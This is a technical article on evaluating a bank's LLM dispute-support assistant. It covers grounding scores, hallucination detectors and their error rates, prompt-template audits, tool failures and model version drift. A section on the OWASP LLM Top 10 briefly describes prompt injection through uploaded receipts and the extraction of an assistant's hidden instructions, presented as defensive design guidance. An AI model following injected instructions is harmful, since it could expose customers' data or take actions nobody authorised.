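A score of 0.8 would pass a threshold of 0.75, but the unsupported claim is the only one the customer asked about. Suppose the store took the payment on June 3 and the bank sent the statement on June 15. Under the policy, she has until August 14 to report the charge, but the assistant told her she had until September 1. If she reports it on August 25, she is 11 days late.

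The score weights all claims equally. An answer with the right deadline and a baseless promise of a text message would also get 0.8. Padding also raises the score, because five more true statements about disputes would bring the bad answer to 0.9 without correcting the deadline. An answer that said almost nothing could get a perfect 1.

### One bad claim or a good average

An alternative is a strict rule under which one unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so the answer gets the lowest of its claims' scores instead of their average. Researchers who build tests of faithfulness generally assume that their human annotators apply this rule. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested that assumption on four collections of summaries, in which each summary had one human verdict. Five language models scored every sentence, and the paper compared the human verdicts with both the average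 and the minimum of the sentence scores.

For all five models, the human verdicts correlated better with the average on two of the collections. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models. The researchers then looked at summaries that people had passed although all five models had flagged the same sentence. A reviewer checked 78 such sentences against their sources and found that 61 were unfaithful. People apparently tend to pass a summary that is mostly right. The bank's reviewers will probably do the same with the five-claim answer unless their screen shows one claim at a time.

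The strict rule has a cost, however. If a check wrongly rejects a supported claim with probability f, and its errors are independent, then it rejects a fully supported answer of n claims with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

With five claims and an f of 2%, the check blocks about 10% of perfectly good answers. With an f of 10%, it blocks 41%. Error rates of that size are realistic. The most accurate model in Zhang and colleagues' tests disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the least accurate on up to 29%. (These figures include missed errors as well as false alarms, so f itself would be lower.)

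The bank could apply the strict rule only to claims that can hurt a customer if wrong, such as deadlines, amounts, the status of a case, and anything the customer must do or has a right to. One unsupported claim of this kind would stop the answer, while an unsupported remark about how card payments work would only go in the trace. The team would then have to sort claims by type, and that step can also go wrong, but deadlines and dollar amounts are fairly easy to recognize.

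### Four ways to test support

A trained support classifier scores how well a passage supports a claim. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) mentions two examples: MiniCheck, which scores whole claims, and LettuceDetect, which marks the individual words that lack support. Such classifiers can be small and fast enough to run while a customer waits, but people must label many answers to train one.

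Classifiers also tend to do worse on errors unlike those they trained on. Chen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of real errors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A classifier scored 99.6% on a collection whose creators had told a model to hallucinate, but only 66% to 69% on two collections of errors that models had made naturally. The planted errors were easier to tell apart from good answers. If the bank tests a classifier on bad answers it told a model to write, it should expect the score to overstate how well the classifier catches natural errors.

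Detectors can also learn shortcuts from their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) notes that in one widely used dataset, errors are much more common in text written from data tables than in the other tasks, so a detector could get a decent score partly by recognizing the task. The paper covers detectors that read a model's internal activity, which the bank couldn't use if it reaches its model through another company's service.

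An LLM judge needs no training data, only the documents and a well-written question, which the bank can change in an afternoon when its policy changes. Chen and colleagues found that a plain LLM judge was competitive with more elaborate detectors, contrary to earlier reports. An LLM judge costs more per answer than a small classifier and is usually slower. It also has biases, such as rating text higher when the same model wrote it.

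Software can check for guessing without labels or source documents by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. If the assistant gives 60 days, 90 days and 120 days on three tries, it is probably guessing. This check works best when the documents don't cover the question. If an expired policy is in the prompt every time, the assistant will keep giving the same wrong deadline, and the check will miss the error. The bank also has to pay for each additional answer.

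Formal checking compares a claim with rules that someone has written in a form that software can execute. The bank's rule might be:

a report is on time if report date ≤ statement date + 60 days

If the assistant tells the customer she has until September 1, the software takes June 15 from her account record, calculates August 14 and rejects the answer. This check doesn't depend on which passages retrieval found, so it catches a deadline copied from an old policy, as long as someone keeps the rules up to date. The arithmetic is reliable, but a model or parser first has to extract the date from an English sentence, and it may make a mistake. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* uses a related method, comparing claims with structured facts. In a pilot on 207 cases, text generated directly from the facts scored 1.0 and a deliberately corrupted version scored 0.593. These results are encouraging,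 but text built from templates is much easier to parse than a chatbot's reply.

Nobody can write an exact rule for whether an explanation is misleading, so formal checking covers only a small part of what the assistant tells customers. But software that can verify the deadline can also calculate it, so the bank can have the software put the deadline into the answer instead of relying on the model to get it right.

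### Benchmarks of grounding

Public benchmarks compare how well different models keep to a document. Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding, one of the best known, with 1,719 examples. Each example contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, now grade the answers under the strict rule, ignoring remarks that need no support. They also fail any answer that avoids the request. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a reply that says only that the company faced challenges fails even though it is grounded in the document.

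The first leader scored 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same questions but replaced the judges and revised their instructions, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. The best score in December 2025 was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since. Google publishes the benchmark, competes in it and supplies one of the two judges, although the second judge reduces the risk that either company's models get favorable treatment.

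The same leaderboard separately tests how well models answer from memory, without a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory but 5 points lower on grounding. A team choosing a model for a document assistant should therefore use the grounding score rather than the combined one.

Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector called HHEM, runs a leaderboard for which models summarize more than 7,700 articles, about half of them complex, in fields such as law and medicine. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The leaderboard also reports an answer rate, because a model could otherwise do well by refusing to summarize difficult articles.

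When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all above 10%. A small, cheap model did better than several of the most capable models of the time. One possible reason is that a model has fewer chances to add its own inferences when it writes a plain summary that stays close to the original wording.

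Vectara's figures depend entirely on HHEM, but the company didn't publish HHEM's error rate with them. If HHEM wrongly flagged 3% of good summaries, a perfect model would score about the same as the leader. Vectara also sells a tool that corrects hallucinations, so it benefits when the rates look high. The ranking may still be right, but the bank shouldn't take 3.3% as an estimate of how often its own assistant will invent something.

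FACTS Grounding wouldn't provide that estimate either, because its designers avoided requests that need mathematical or logical reasoning. The bank's customers are asking for a date that depends on when their statement went out.

### How often detectors are wrong

Other benchmarks test the detectors rather than the models that write the answers. RAGTruth (2024) contains 17,790 answers from six models, with human labels for the errors. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes RAGTruth's four types of error: evident conflicts with the source, subtle conflicts, evident baseless additions, and subtle baseless additions.

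*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that rechecking 408 of the examples increased the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. Under the original labels, a detector could lose points for finding an error the annotators had missed. The paper introduces RAGTruth-Enhance, a corrected version of the whole test set.

Chen and colleagues, at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, built a successor called TRIVIA+ with 3,224 answers and much longer documents, up to 94,000 characters. Annotators labeled every sentence, and up to six people looked at each answer. To collect more errors, the researchers selected questions where one model's answer shared little wording with the reference answer, so the 35% of answers with hallucinations is not a natural rate. Their main finding was that current detectors still need much improvement.

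The judges behind FACTS Grounding show how far. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 answers, of which 68 were ungrounded. Their published rates imply these counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly flagged (of 252) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 (68%) | 69 (27%) | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 (49%) | 42 (17%) | 76% |
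| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with older instructions | 10 (15%) | 3 (1%) | 81% |

The second column gives each judge's recall, the share of real failures it catches. The third gives its false alarm rate, the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. Accuracy is close to useless here because a judge that approved everything would have been right 79% of the time, more often than either of the judges the researchers chose. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the candidates but missed 58 of the 68 failures.

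An evaluator can estimate the overall failure rate well and still make a poor guardrail. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 75 answers as ungrounded, close to the true number of 68, but only 33 of those 75 were actually ungrounded. Its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out in the total, but a guardrail that blocked every flagged answer would have withheld 42 grounded answers from customers and let 35 ungrounded ones through.

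The judges may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. If the human raters passed some answers that were only mostly right, as Zhang and colleagues found elsewhere, some of the apparent false alarms were correct. Newer models are probably better judges too, but the bank should not assume how much better. It can rely only on an error rate measured on its own answers, with labels from someone who knows the policy.

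### What to do with an unsupported claim

The simplest response to a flagged claim is to remove it. Removing the baseless promise of a text message leaves a useful answer, but removing the 90-day deadline would leave the customer with four true statements and no answer to her question. Removing a phrase can also create an error if it was a condition on something that stays in.

The application could instead regenerate the answer, giving the model the verdict and the right passage. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) tests a method of this general type, called catch-n-repair, on scripts that models write from documents. Faithfulness scores rose for every model tested, under two different LLM judges. This makes it less likely that the gains came from one judge's bias, although both judges could miss the same errors. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented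 Generation* measures both how well grounded the repaired answer is and how much of the original it keeps. The bank should also measure both, because repairs may otherwise delete whatever is hard to verify.

Each retry also gives an ungrounded answer another chance to get past the judge. Suppose the judge catches 49% of ungrounded answers, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and the model makes the same mistake on its second attempt. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge catches both attempts only 24% of the time, so the ungrounded answer reaches the customer 76% of the time instead of 51%. The bank should allow at most one retry, and only after changing something, such as the passages in the prompt.

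Quoting the source is often the better choice for a claim about the customer's rights. The application replaces the model's sentence about the deadline with the policy's wording and a link. If the flag was a false alarm, the customer's answer is only a little harder to read. The bank must make sure the quotation comes from the current debit-card policy.

If the assistant has nothing suitable to quote, it can abstain by telling the customer that it can't confirm the answer and where she can get one. Abstaining is safer than guessing, but if a team measures only unsupported claims, its assistant's score will improve every time it refuses to answer. The bank should track the share of questions the assistant answers, much as Vectara does, and have the specialist read some of the refusals.

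The last option is to escalate to a person. With a false alarm rate of 17%, a judge would send staff about 6,700 of the bank's 40,000 monthly conversations even if every answer were grounded (counting one answer per conversation), so the bank can't escalate every flag. It makes sense to escalate when the documents don't cover the question and the customer could lose money or a legal right, such as when someone disputes a payment on a dead parent's account. Once the specialist has replied, the bank can add the answer to its documents so that the assistant has a source to follow the next time a customer asks.

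## Failures caused by prompts, tools and version changes

In three of the dispute specialist's six notes, customers reported a payment error and the assistant never offered a case. A context-adherence check would miss this problem. The assistant's instructions mention only the word "dispute." A better model might have inferred that the bank also wanted cases offered for payment errors, but this was not in the instructions.

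In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Microsoft security researcher Vinay (2025) argues that teams should treat such breakdowns as failures of the system rather than the model. The paper lists fifteen failure modes in three groups. Reasoning failures arise inside the model even when its prompt is correct. Input and context failures come from what the model receives. System and operational failures occur where the model's output passes to other software. The examples below apply the list to the bank.

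| Group | Failure mode | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hallucination | Assistant invents a dispute fee |
| Reasoning | Self-contradiction | Says 60 days, then 90 days two messages later |
| Reasoning | Planning collapse or looping | Asks for the payment date again and again |
| Reasoning | Overconfidence | States a guess as a certainty |
| Reasoning | Ignoring task constraints | Writes six paragraphs when the limit is two sentences |
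| Input and context | Ambiguous or incomplete prompt | Instructions don't define a dispute |
| Input and context | Prompt injection | An uploaded receipt contains text addressed to the model |
| Input and context | Lost context | Assistant loses track of which payment the customer chose |
| Input and context | Unfamiliar input | Customer disputes a payment on a dead parent's account |
| Input and context | Conflicting instructions | Prompt demands both brevity and full detail |
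| System and operations | Wrong tool call | Call leaves out the payment number |
| System and operations | Tool failure | Case system times out |
| System and operations | Breakdown between agents | One model hands over a dispute without the amount |
| System and operations | Broken business rule | Assistant opens a case for a stolen card that nobody has blocked |
| System and operations | Cost cutting | A cheaper model takes over at busy times and misses more disputes |

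Vinay assembled the list from published research and did not measure how common each failure mode is. The groups also overlap. For example, Vinay classifies ignoring task constraints as a reasoning failure but writes that conflicting instructions, which belong to the input group, often trigger it. The list is therefore more useful for suggesting failures to look for than for classifying the ones a team has found.

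### Failures that look like the model's fault

When instructions are ambiguous, a model usually picks one interpretation without asking, and the rest of its output is consistent with that interpretation. If the conclusion is wrong, engineers blame the model's reasoning rather than the ambiguous instructions. When instructions conflict, the model may follow different ones on different runs. According to Vinay, teams often attribute this inconsistency to an unreliable model when the cause is an unresolved conflict in the prompt.

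Lost context can make a model's behavior look random. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an application may drop the oldest messages from a long conversation. Suppose a customer selects the $64 payment, asks a dozen questions about how disputes work, and then says, "OK, go ahead." If the application has dropped the message with the selection, the model may open a case for some other payment. An engineer reading the whole conversation will think the model ignored the customer, so the trace has to show the exact text the model received. The application can prevent this failure by storing the selected payment in a separate field and including it with every request.

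A violation of a business rule is hard to notice because the output is valid. In the stolen-card example, the tool call has every required field and the case system accepts it. But the bank's procedure is to block the card first, and the thief can keep using the card until someone blocks it. No error message appears because the software doesn't contain the rule.

The team can test for all of these by giving a capable new employee the exact text the model received. If that person can't tell what the bank wanted either, replacing the model probably won't fix the problem for long.

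### Auditing a prompt template

Suppose the bank's prompt template contains these instructions, followed by slots for the documents and the customer's message:

> 1. You help customers with debit-card payments.
> 2. Answer only from the documents below.
> 3. Keep every answer to two sentences.
> 4. Explain all of the customer's options and deadlines.
> 5. If a request is unclear, ask a question.
> 6. Don't ask customers about payments that are already in our records.
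> 7. When a customer asks for a dispute, open a case.
> 8. Be warm and reassuring.

The team begins the audit by listing everything the assistant should do, whether or not it is in the prompt. It draws these requirements from the failure inventory, the dispute policy and customer complaints, then marks each one as stated, unstated or in conflict with something else.

| Requirement | In the prompt? | Finding |
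|---|---|---|
| Answers come from the documents | Line 2 | No instruction for a question the documents don't cover |
| Answers are short | Line 3 | Conflicts with line 4 |
| Assistant asks which payment the customer means | Line 5 | Conflicts with line 6 when the records show two similar payments |
| A description of a payment error counts as a dispute | No | Line 7 covers only customers who ask for one |
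| A deadline comes with the date it runs from | No | Model has to guess that this matters |
| Customer need not contact the store first | No | An old FAQ page could supply the opposite |
| Assistant never promises a refund | No | Line 8 may encourage it to |
| Assistant announces a case only when it has a case number | No | A code check should enforce this |

The team finds conflicts by comparing the instructions in pairs. Eight instructions make 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs, which a person can check in a few minutes. But 100 instructions make 4,950 pairs, and commercial prompts can contain that many. *Arbiter* (2026) examined the prompts of three coding agents and reports that they range from 245 to 1,490 lines. It describes software that divides a prompt into blocks and tests pairs of blocks against formal rules. In one of its examples, one section of a prompt requires the model to always use a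 certain tool, and another section forbids using it.

Conflicts like those in the bank's prompt are common. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) searched 407 system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user message. It found wording that asks for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of them, and wording both for and against asking clarifying questions in 85. Such wording is worth checking but isn't necessarily contradictory, because a prompt can reasonably ask for short greetings and thorough explanations. Most of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed, so some may be incomplete.

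Models usually don't report conflicting instructions while carrying out a task. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictory demands to requests for emails, stories and plans, such as asking for both exactly five sentences and at least ten. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet achieved an F1 score of 87.3%. When simply given the conflicting request, it told the user about the problem in only 45% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested. GPT-4o, an older model, went straight to an answer 97.5% of the time when there were one or two conflicts.

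*Arbiter* concludes that the model carrying out a prompt can't also audit it. Results from He et al. suggest a weaker rule, since the same models detected conflicts well when that was their only task. The bank can therefore have its usual model audit the prompt, but in a separate run before release, because a warning during a conversation would go to the customer, who can't change the prompt. A person should still look for conflicts between different kinds of instruction, which are harder for models to detect. In the same tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% on conflicts within one kind, such as two length limits, but 74.6% on conflicts between kinds. For example, line 8 of the bank's prompt, about tone, could conflict with line 2, about sources, if the model comforts a customer by offering a refund that no document mentions.

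### What happens to unstated requirements

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models guess what a prompt leaves out. The study used 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and omitted the other ten. Scripts and LLM judges then checked every output against all 20. On a sample that people also checked, the judges agreed with them 95.6% of the time.

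In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did much better on format requirements (70.7%) than on conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning a traveler about the weather when it matters. On average, omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6%. This is a problem for the bank because most of its important rules are conditional, such as what to do if the card is stolen or if an investigation takes more than 10 business days.

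The rate at which a model met a requirement also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. A team can use this variation to find requirements missing from its prompt. The bank might write four versions of its prompt that a careful employee would consider equivalent, then run 20 test questions five times with each version, for 400 answers. The questions have to trigger the conditional rules. If three versions almost always give the date a deadline runs from and the fourth does so half the time, the assistant has been guessing that it should include the date.

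Repeating a question won't reveal every gap, however. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed details from programming tasks and compared a model's repeated answers. Inconsistency rose by a factor of 2.79 on average, but on a large share of the incomplete tasks the model used the same interpretation every time. If the bank's assistant always treated "I never bought this" as a general question, the team could find the error only by checking the answers against its list of requirements.

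Customers' messages leave things out too. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) warns that AI research agents given a vague question may return a well-cited answer to a different or broader one, usually without mentioning that information was missing. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) generated guidelines on what users should specify for each kind of task. Following them improved average performance by 15% to 82%. When models used the guidelines to ask users for missing information, the share of incomplete programming problems they solved on the first try rose by 33 percentage points. For the bank, a guideline for disputes might list the payment, the amount and what went wrong.

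### How much to put in the prompt

Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them, so adding every requirement the audit found missing could cause new failures. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models followed 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o followed 85.0%, missing about three per answer on average. Llama 3.3, a smaller model, followed 79.7%. These models date from 2024, and current ones should handle longer lists, but the bank would have to test how much longer.

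The researchers also tried software that searches for the best set of requirements to state and leaves out those the model follows anyway. With Llama 3.3, this improved performance by 3.8% on average and shortened prompts by more than 40%. But they also found that unstated requirements are more likely to break when the model changes, so a prompt shortened for one model may fail on the next. The bank can safely leave out "use short paragraphs" if the model already does so, but it should state the rule about contacting the store even if the model already follows it, because a later failure could cost a customer money.

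The bank could replace lines 3 and 4 with "Answer the question asked, in up to four sentences. If you give a deadline, give the date it runs from." Lines 5 and 6 could become "If more than one payment fits the customer's description, ask which one." In line 7, the bank could tell the model to offer to open a case whenever a customer describes a payment they didn't make, a wrong amount or a double charge. The team then reruns the 400 tests, because new wording can make the model fail a requirement it used to meet.

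### Turning a prompt into checks

A prompt template also suggests what to check. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that developers often respond to a bad output by adding an instruction, so the edits to a prompt are a rough record of the failures its developers have seen. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt for writing notes that recommend movies, the developer limited the notes to 100 words in the fourth version, which suggests a word-count check. In the seventh, the developer told the model not to mention race or other sensitive attributes, which suggests a check for such references.

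SPADE has a language model describe possible checks for each prompt edit and then write them as code. A few edits can produce more than 50 checks, many of them redundant or wrong. SPADE therefore runs the checks on outputs the developer has labeled good or bad, and searches for the smallest set that catches the known bad outputs while keeping false alarms below a limit. This could discard a useful word-count check because no labeled output was too long, so SPADE also keeps checks for failures that no other selected check would cover. On nine applications with about 75 labeled outputs each, it produced 14% fewer checks and 21% fewer false alarms than simpler methods.

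Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTEVALS*, applied the idea on a larger scale. They collected 2,087 prompt templates that developers had shared publicly through LangChain, a company that makes tools for LLM applications, and produced 12,623 criteria for checking the outputs, or about six per template. They sorted the criteria into six types, which came from earlier interviews with 51 developers. The bank's prompt could yield at least one check of each type:

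| Type of constraint | Possible check at the bank |
|---|---|
| Structured output | Request to open a case has every required field |
| Multiple choice | Reason for the dispute is on the bank's list |
| Length | Answer has no more than four sentences |
| Semantic (what the answer covers or leaves out) | Answer is about debit cards |
| Stylistic | Answer is polite |
| Preventing hallucination | Documents support every deadline |

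GPT-4o wrote the criteria in three steps. It drafted a list for each template, added requirements it had missed, and removed criteria that were wrong, redundant, irrelevant or hard to check. When the researchers reviewed a sample of first drafts, they had to add an average of 1.35 criteria per template and remove 1.1. When they reviewed the finished lists for 200 templates, they added an average of fewer than 0.02 criteria per list and removed fewer than 0.2.

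The paper illustrates good and bad criteria with a prompt for up to five highlights from a financial table, written in a professional tone. "No more than five highlights" is a good criterion because the limit is in the prompt and software can check it. "No repeated highlights" is also good, although the prompt only implies it. "Highlights should be specific" is bad because it is vague, and "no spelling mistakes" is bad because it would apply to almost any task. The paper treats "professional tone" as a good criterion, but two reviewers could easily disagree about whether an answer meets it.

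Vir and colleagues also trained two small models to write criteria, and these scored about 21% higher than GPT-4o working in a single step. The score measures similarity to lists that GPT-4o had produced in three steps, so it shows that a small model can imitate the longer process cheaply, but not that the criteria catch the failures that matter to a particular business. The researchers acknowledge that lists written by a model may miss some of what developers intended, and say that working with the developers of each prompt would be better.

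A more basic limit of any method that starts from the prompt is that a requirement missing from the prompt will usually be missing from the checks too. The bank's original template doesn't mention contacting the store first, so nothing in it would lead a model to propose a check for that. Errors carry over as well. If someone had written "60 days from the purchase" in the template, the resulting check would reject correct answers. The team should derive checks from the audited list of requirements and the failure inventory, and use the prompt mainly to find anything the team has overlooked.

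### Wrong tool calls

A model can call a tool that doesn't exist, or call a real one with invalid details. Ordinary software catches most of these errors by comparing the call with a list of tools and the fields each one requires. Wrong calls with valid details are harder to catch. Suppose a customer has two $64 payments to the same store, one legitimate and one fraudulent, and the assistant opens a fraud case for the legitimate one. The payment exists and belongs to the customer, so the call passes every format and permission check. The simplest safeguard is to show the customer the payment's date and amount and have them confirm it before the case opens.

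A tool can fail even when the model calls it correctly. For example, the case system might time out after recording a case but before returning its number. If the assistant tries again, the bank has two cases for one payment. If it gives up, it may tell the customer that no case exists when one does. Engineers usually solve this by attaching a unique identifier to each request, so that the case system recognizes the second attempt and returns the original case number. According to Vinay, teams often blame the model for tool failures like this one. They also look for faults in the outside system when the model sent it a bad request.

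Returning feedback on a rejected tool call, as GuardianAgentBench does, helps when a field is missing, but not when every field is valid and the call makes the wrong payment.

### Untrusted text and the OWASP Top 10

The assistant's prompt also contains text that the bank didn't write, such as the customer's messages, uploaded receipts and the merchant's name on a payment. A model reads this text along with its instructions and can't reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection occurs when someone's input changes the model's behavior in a way the developer didn't intend. The customer may not be the attacker, because the input could come from a document they uploaded in good faith.

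Prompt injection ranks first in the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP (2026) dates the latest edition August 3, 2026. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* lists sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, and unbounded consumption take the next three places. Misinformation is seventh and hidden context exposure eighth, ahead of weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, with improper output handling last. The categories are the same as in 2025, but eight changed places and one was renamed, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

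For this edition, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents, and the two sometimes differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says few successful attacks reach public databases because teams work hard to stop them. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if experts overrated the risk. The bank doesn't have to settle this, because the measures that limit prompt injection also limit the damage from errors the model makes without an attack.

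OWASP's main advice is to assume that the model will eventually follow an instruction it shouldn't, and to limit what it can then do. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, is therefore a major concern for an assistant with tools. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, gives three causes: tools with functions the application doesn't need, tools with more access than they need, and high-impact actions taken without anyone's approval. The bank's assistant would have all three problems if its case tool could also close cases, worked on every customer's account, and ran without confirmation. The bank should give it a tool that only opens cases, under the identity of the logged-in customer. The case system should check permission on every request, because a model that has been manipulated can't be relied on to enforce its own limits.

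Five other entries also bear on the bank's design:

| OWASP entry | At the bank | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | Answer includes another customer's payment | Application loads only the logged-in customer's records |
| Unbounded consumption | One account sends thousands of long requests | Limit on requests per customer |
| Hidden context exposure | Customer gets the assistant to reveal its instructions | No passwords or secrets in the prompt |
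| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Search returns text from another customer's upload | Separate storage for each customer's files |
| Improper output handling | App runs code that appears in an answer | App displays answers as plain text |

Misinformation covers the unsupported claims that context-adherence checks are meant to detect. Supply chain risks and poisoning matter more to a team that downloads or trains its own model, but anyone who can edit the document store can also corrupt the answers from the bank's application.

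An instruction to keep the prompt secret gives little protection. In Patsakis and colleagues' collection, 35 of 62 companies had at least one defense against prompt injection in their prompts. Most of those companies relied only on telling the model not to reveal its instructions, and many of their prompts are in the collection because they leaked.

### When a model or document changes

An assistant can start to fail even when nobody at the bank has changed its code, because the company that supplies the model may update it, sometimes without telling customers. Vinay calls this version drift in the paper's abstract but doesn't include it in the fifteen failure modes. It fits better as a cause, since an update can produce almost any of them.

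Yang and colleagues measured the effect of model updates across three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Performance on a requirement fell in 22.9% of cases and otherwise stayed the same or improved. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 14% less likely than the May version to mention customer support information. A similar update at the bank could leave fewer customers knowing how to reach a person, while the answers otherwise looked normal.

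The bank can reduce unexpected changes in behavior by requesting a specific dated version of the model, if its supplier offers one. Suppliers retire old versions, so the bank will eventually have to switch. Before each switch, the team should rerun its tests for every requirement on the audited list, including those it left out of the prompt. Saving these tests as a regression suite makes rerunning them routine.

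Prompts change too. Patsakis and colleagues found that an average of 1,319 words were added or removed between consecutive versions of the system prompts Anthropic publishes for its Claude Sonnet models. Prompts also contain details that go out of date, such as links, dates and model names. Patsakis and colleagues recommend version control, regression tests and software that searches for stale references and contradictory instructions. At the bank, that software could flag any phone number or deadline written directly into the template, where staff are unlikely to look when the policy changes.

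Even a document update that changes no facts can cause a failure. For example, the compliance team might reissue the debit-card policy with its deadlines in a table instead of paragraphs. Retrieval works with short passages, so it may now return the row containing "60 days" without the heading "from the date of the statement."

To find the cause of such failures, the bank has to record in every trace which versions of the model, prompt, documents and tools were in use. Suppose it changes its model and reissues the policy in the same week, and the assistant starts counting deadlines from the purchase date. The team can rerun 40 saved deadline questions on all four combinations of old or new model with old or new policy. If the errors appear with the new model under either policy, the model update caused them. If they appear only when both are new, restoring either old version will stop them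 while the team works on a fix.

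## Errors specific to the use case

Even if the bank fixes its prompt, tools and version records, the assistant can still do the wrong job. Suppose a customer points to a $64 payment and writes, "I never bought this." The assistant finds a help page about returning goods to that store and replies:

> I'm sorry about the trouble! This store accepts returns within 30 days if you have the receipt, and refunds usually reach your account within a week. Can I help with anything else?

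The help page supports every claim in this answer, so the answer gets a perfect context-adherence score of 1. It also passes filters for toxic language and personal data. A guardrail on tool calls has nothing to check, because the assistant didn't call a tool. But the customer has no receipt and nothing to return, and nobody at the bank will investigate the payment. If she concludes that only the store can help, she may miss the deadline for reporting the payment.

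A pleasant tone is weak evidence that an answer is complete or correct. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a blinded comparison of replies to messages from prostate cancer patients. A system based on GPT-4o did particularly well on empathy and clarity, while the clinic staff's replies tended to score higher on completeness and correctness.

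Supplying the right documents prevents only some errors. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) analyzes experts' comments on 104 answers. When the models received the relevant statutes, complaints about missing or incorrect statutes fell from 11 of 32 answers to 6 of 36. Complaints that an answer applied the law poorly to the facts hardly changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36. The bank's assistant could likewise receive the dispute policy and still fail to apply it to a message like "I never bought this."

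### Judging the outcome

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a simulated bank support desk with a scoring rule that would catch the missed dispute. A conversation succeeds only if it leads to the right action or leaves the bank's records in the correct state, and also gives the customer every required fact. The reply about returns fails both requirements.

Current models often make the right decision but don't finish the work. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, eight times on each of 25 banking assignments. The models reached an acceptable main decision in 574 of the 800 attempts, but left required actions incomplete in 173 of those 574 (30%). Three assignments account for nearly half of the 173, so the rate could differ substantially on another set of tasks.

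Scores that give partial credit can hide an application's failure to complete whole cases. In *STAGE*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the Canadian bank BMO tested inexpensive models on 50 synthetic card-dispute cases. When one agent handled a long procedure alone, it carried out 46% to 70% of the required operations, depending on the model, but never completed a whole case correctly. The researchers then divided the procedure into small tasks and had ordinary software choose the next one. With this design, the same models completed 70% to 91% of the long cases. The written procedure must be correct, however, because the software will also enforce any wrong steps in it.

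### Questions for the dispute specialist

An engineer can see from a trace that no case exists, but may not know that there should be one. The team therefore puts five questions to the dispute specialist about each kind of request:

| Question | Specialist's answer for "I never bought this" |
|---|---|
| What outcome does the customer need? | A case for the right payment, and a case number |
| Which omissions matter? | Not offering a case, or not giving the deadline. Leaving out how card payments work is fine |
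| Which advice is out of scope? | Predicting whether she will get her money back, or whether she should sue the store |
| Who could the error harm? | The customer, and anyone who shares the account if a thief keeps using the card |
| Can someone reverse it? | Yes, if someone notices before the deadline |

After the last answer, the specialist should also consider who would notice the error. If the assistant opens two cases for one disputed payment, an investigator will see both and close one, but if it opens none, the bank has no record that would prompt anyone to look. The specialist should therefore treat a missed dispute as harder to reverse than a duplicate case, even though opening a case takes only a minute.

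The answers apply to one kind of request and may be wrong for another. Suppose a different customer asks, "Can I return these shoes?" and receives the same reply about receipts and refunds. The assistant again doesn't offer a case, but this customer doesn't need one.

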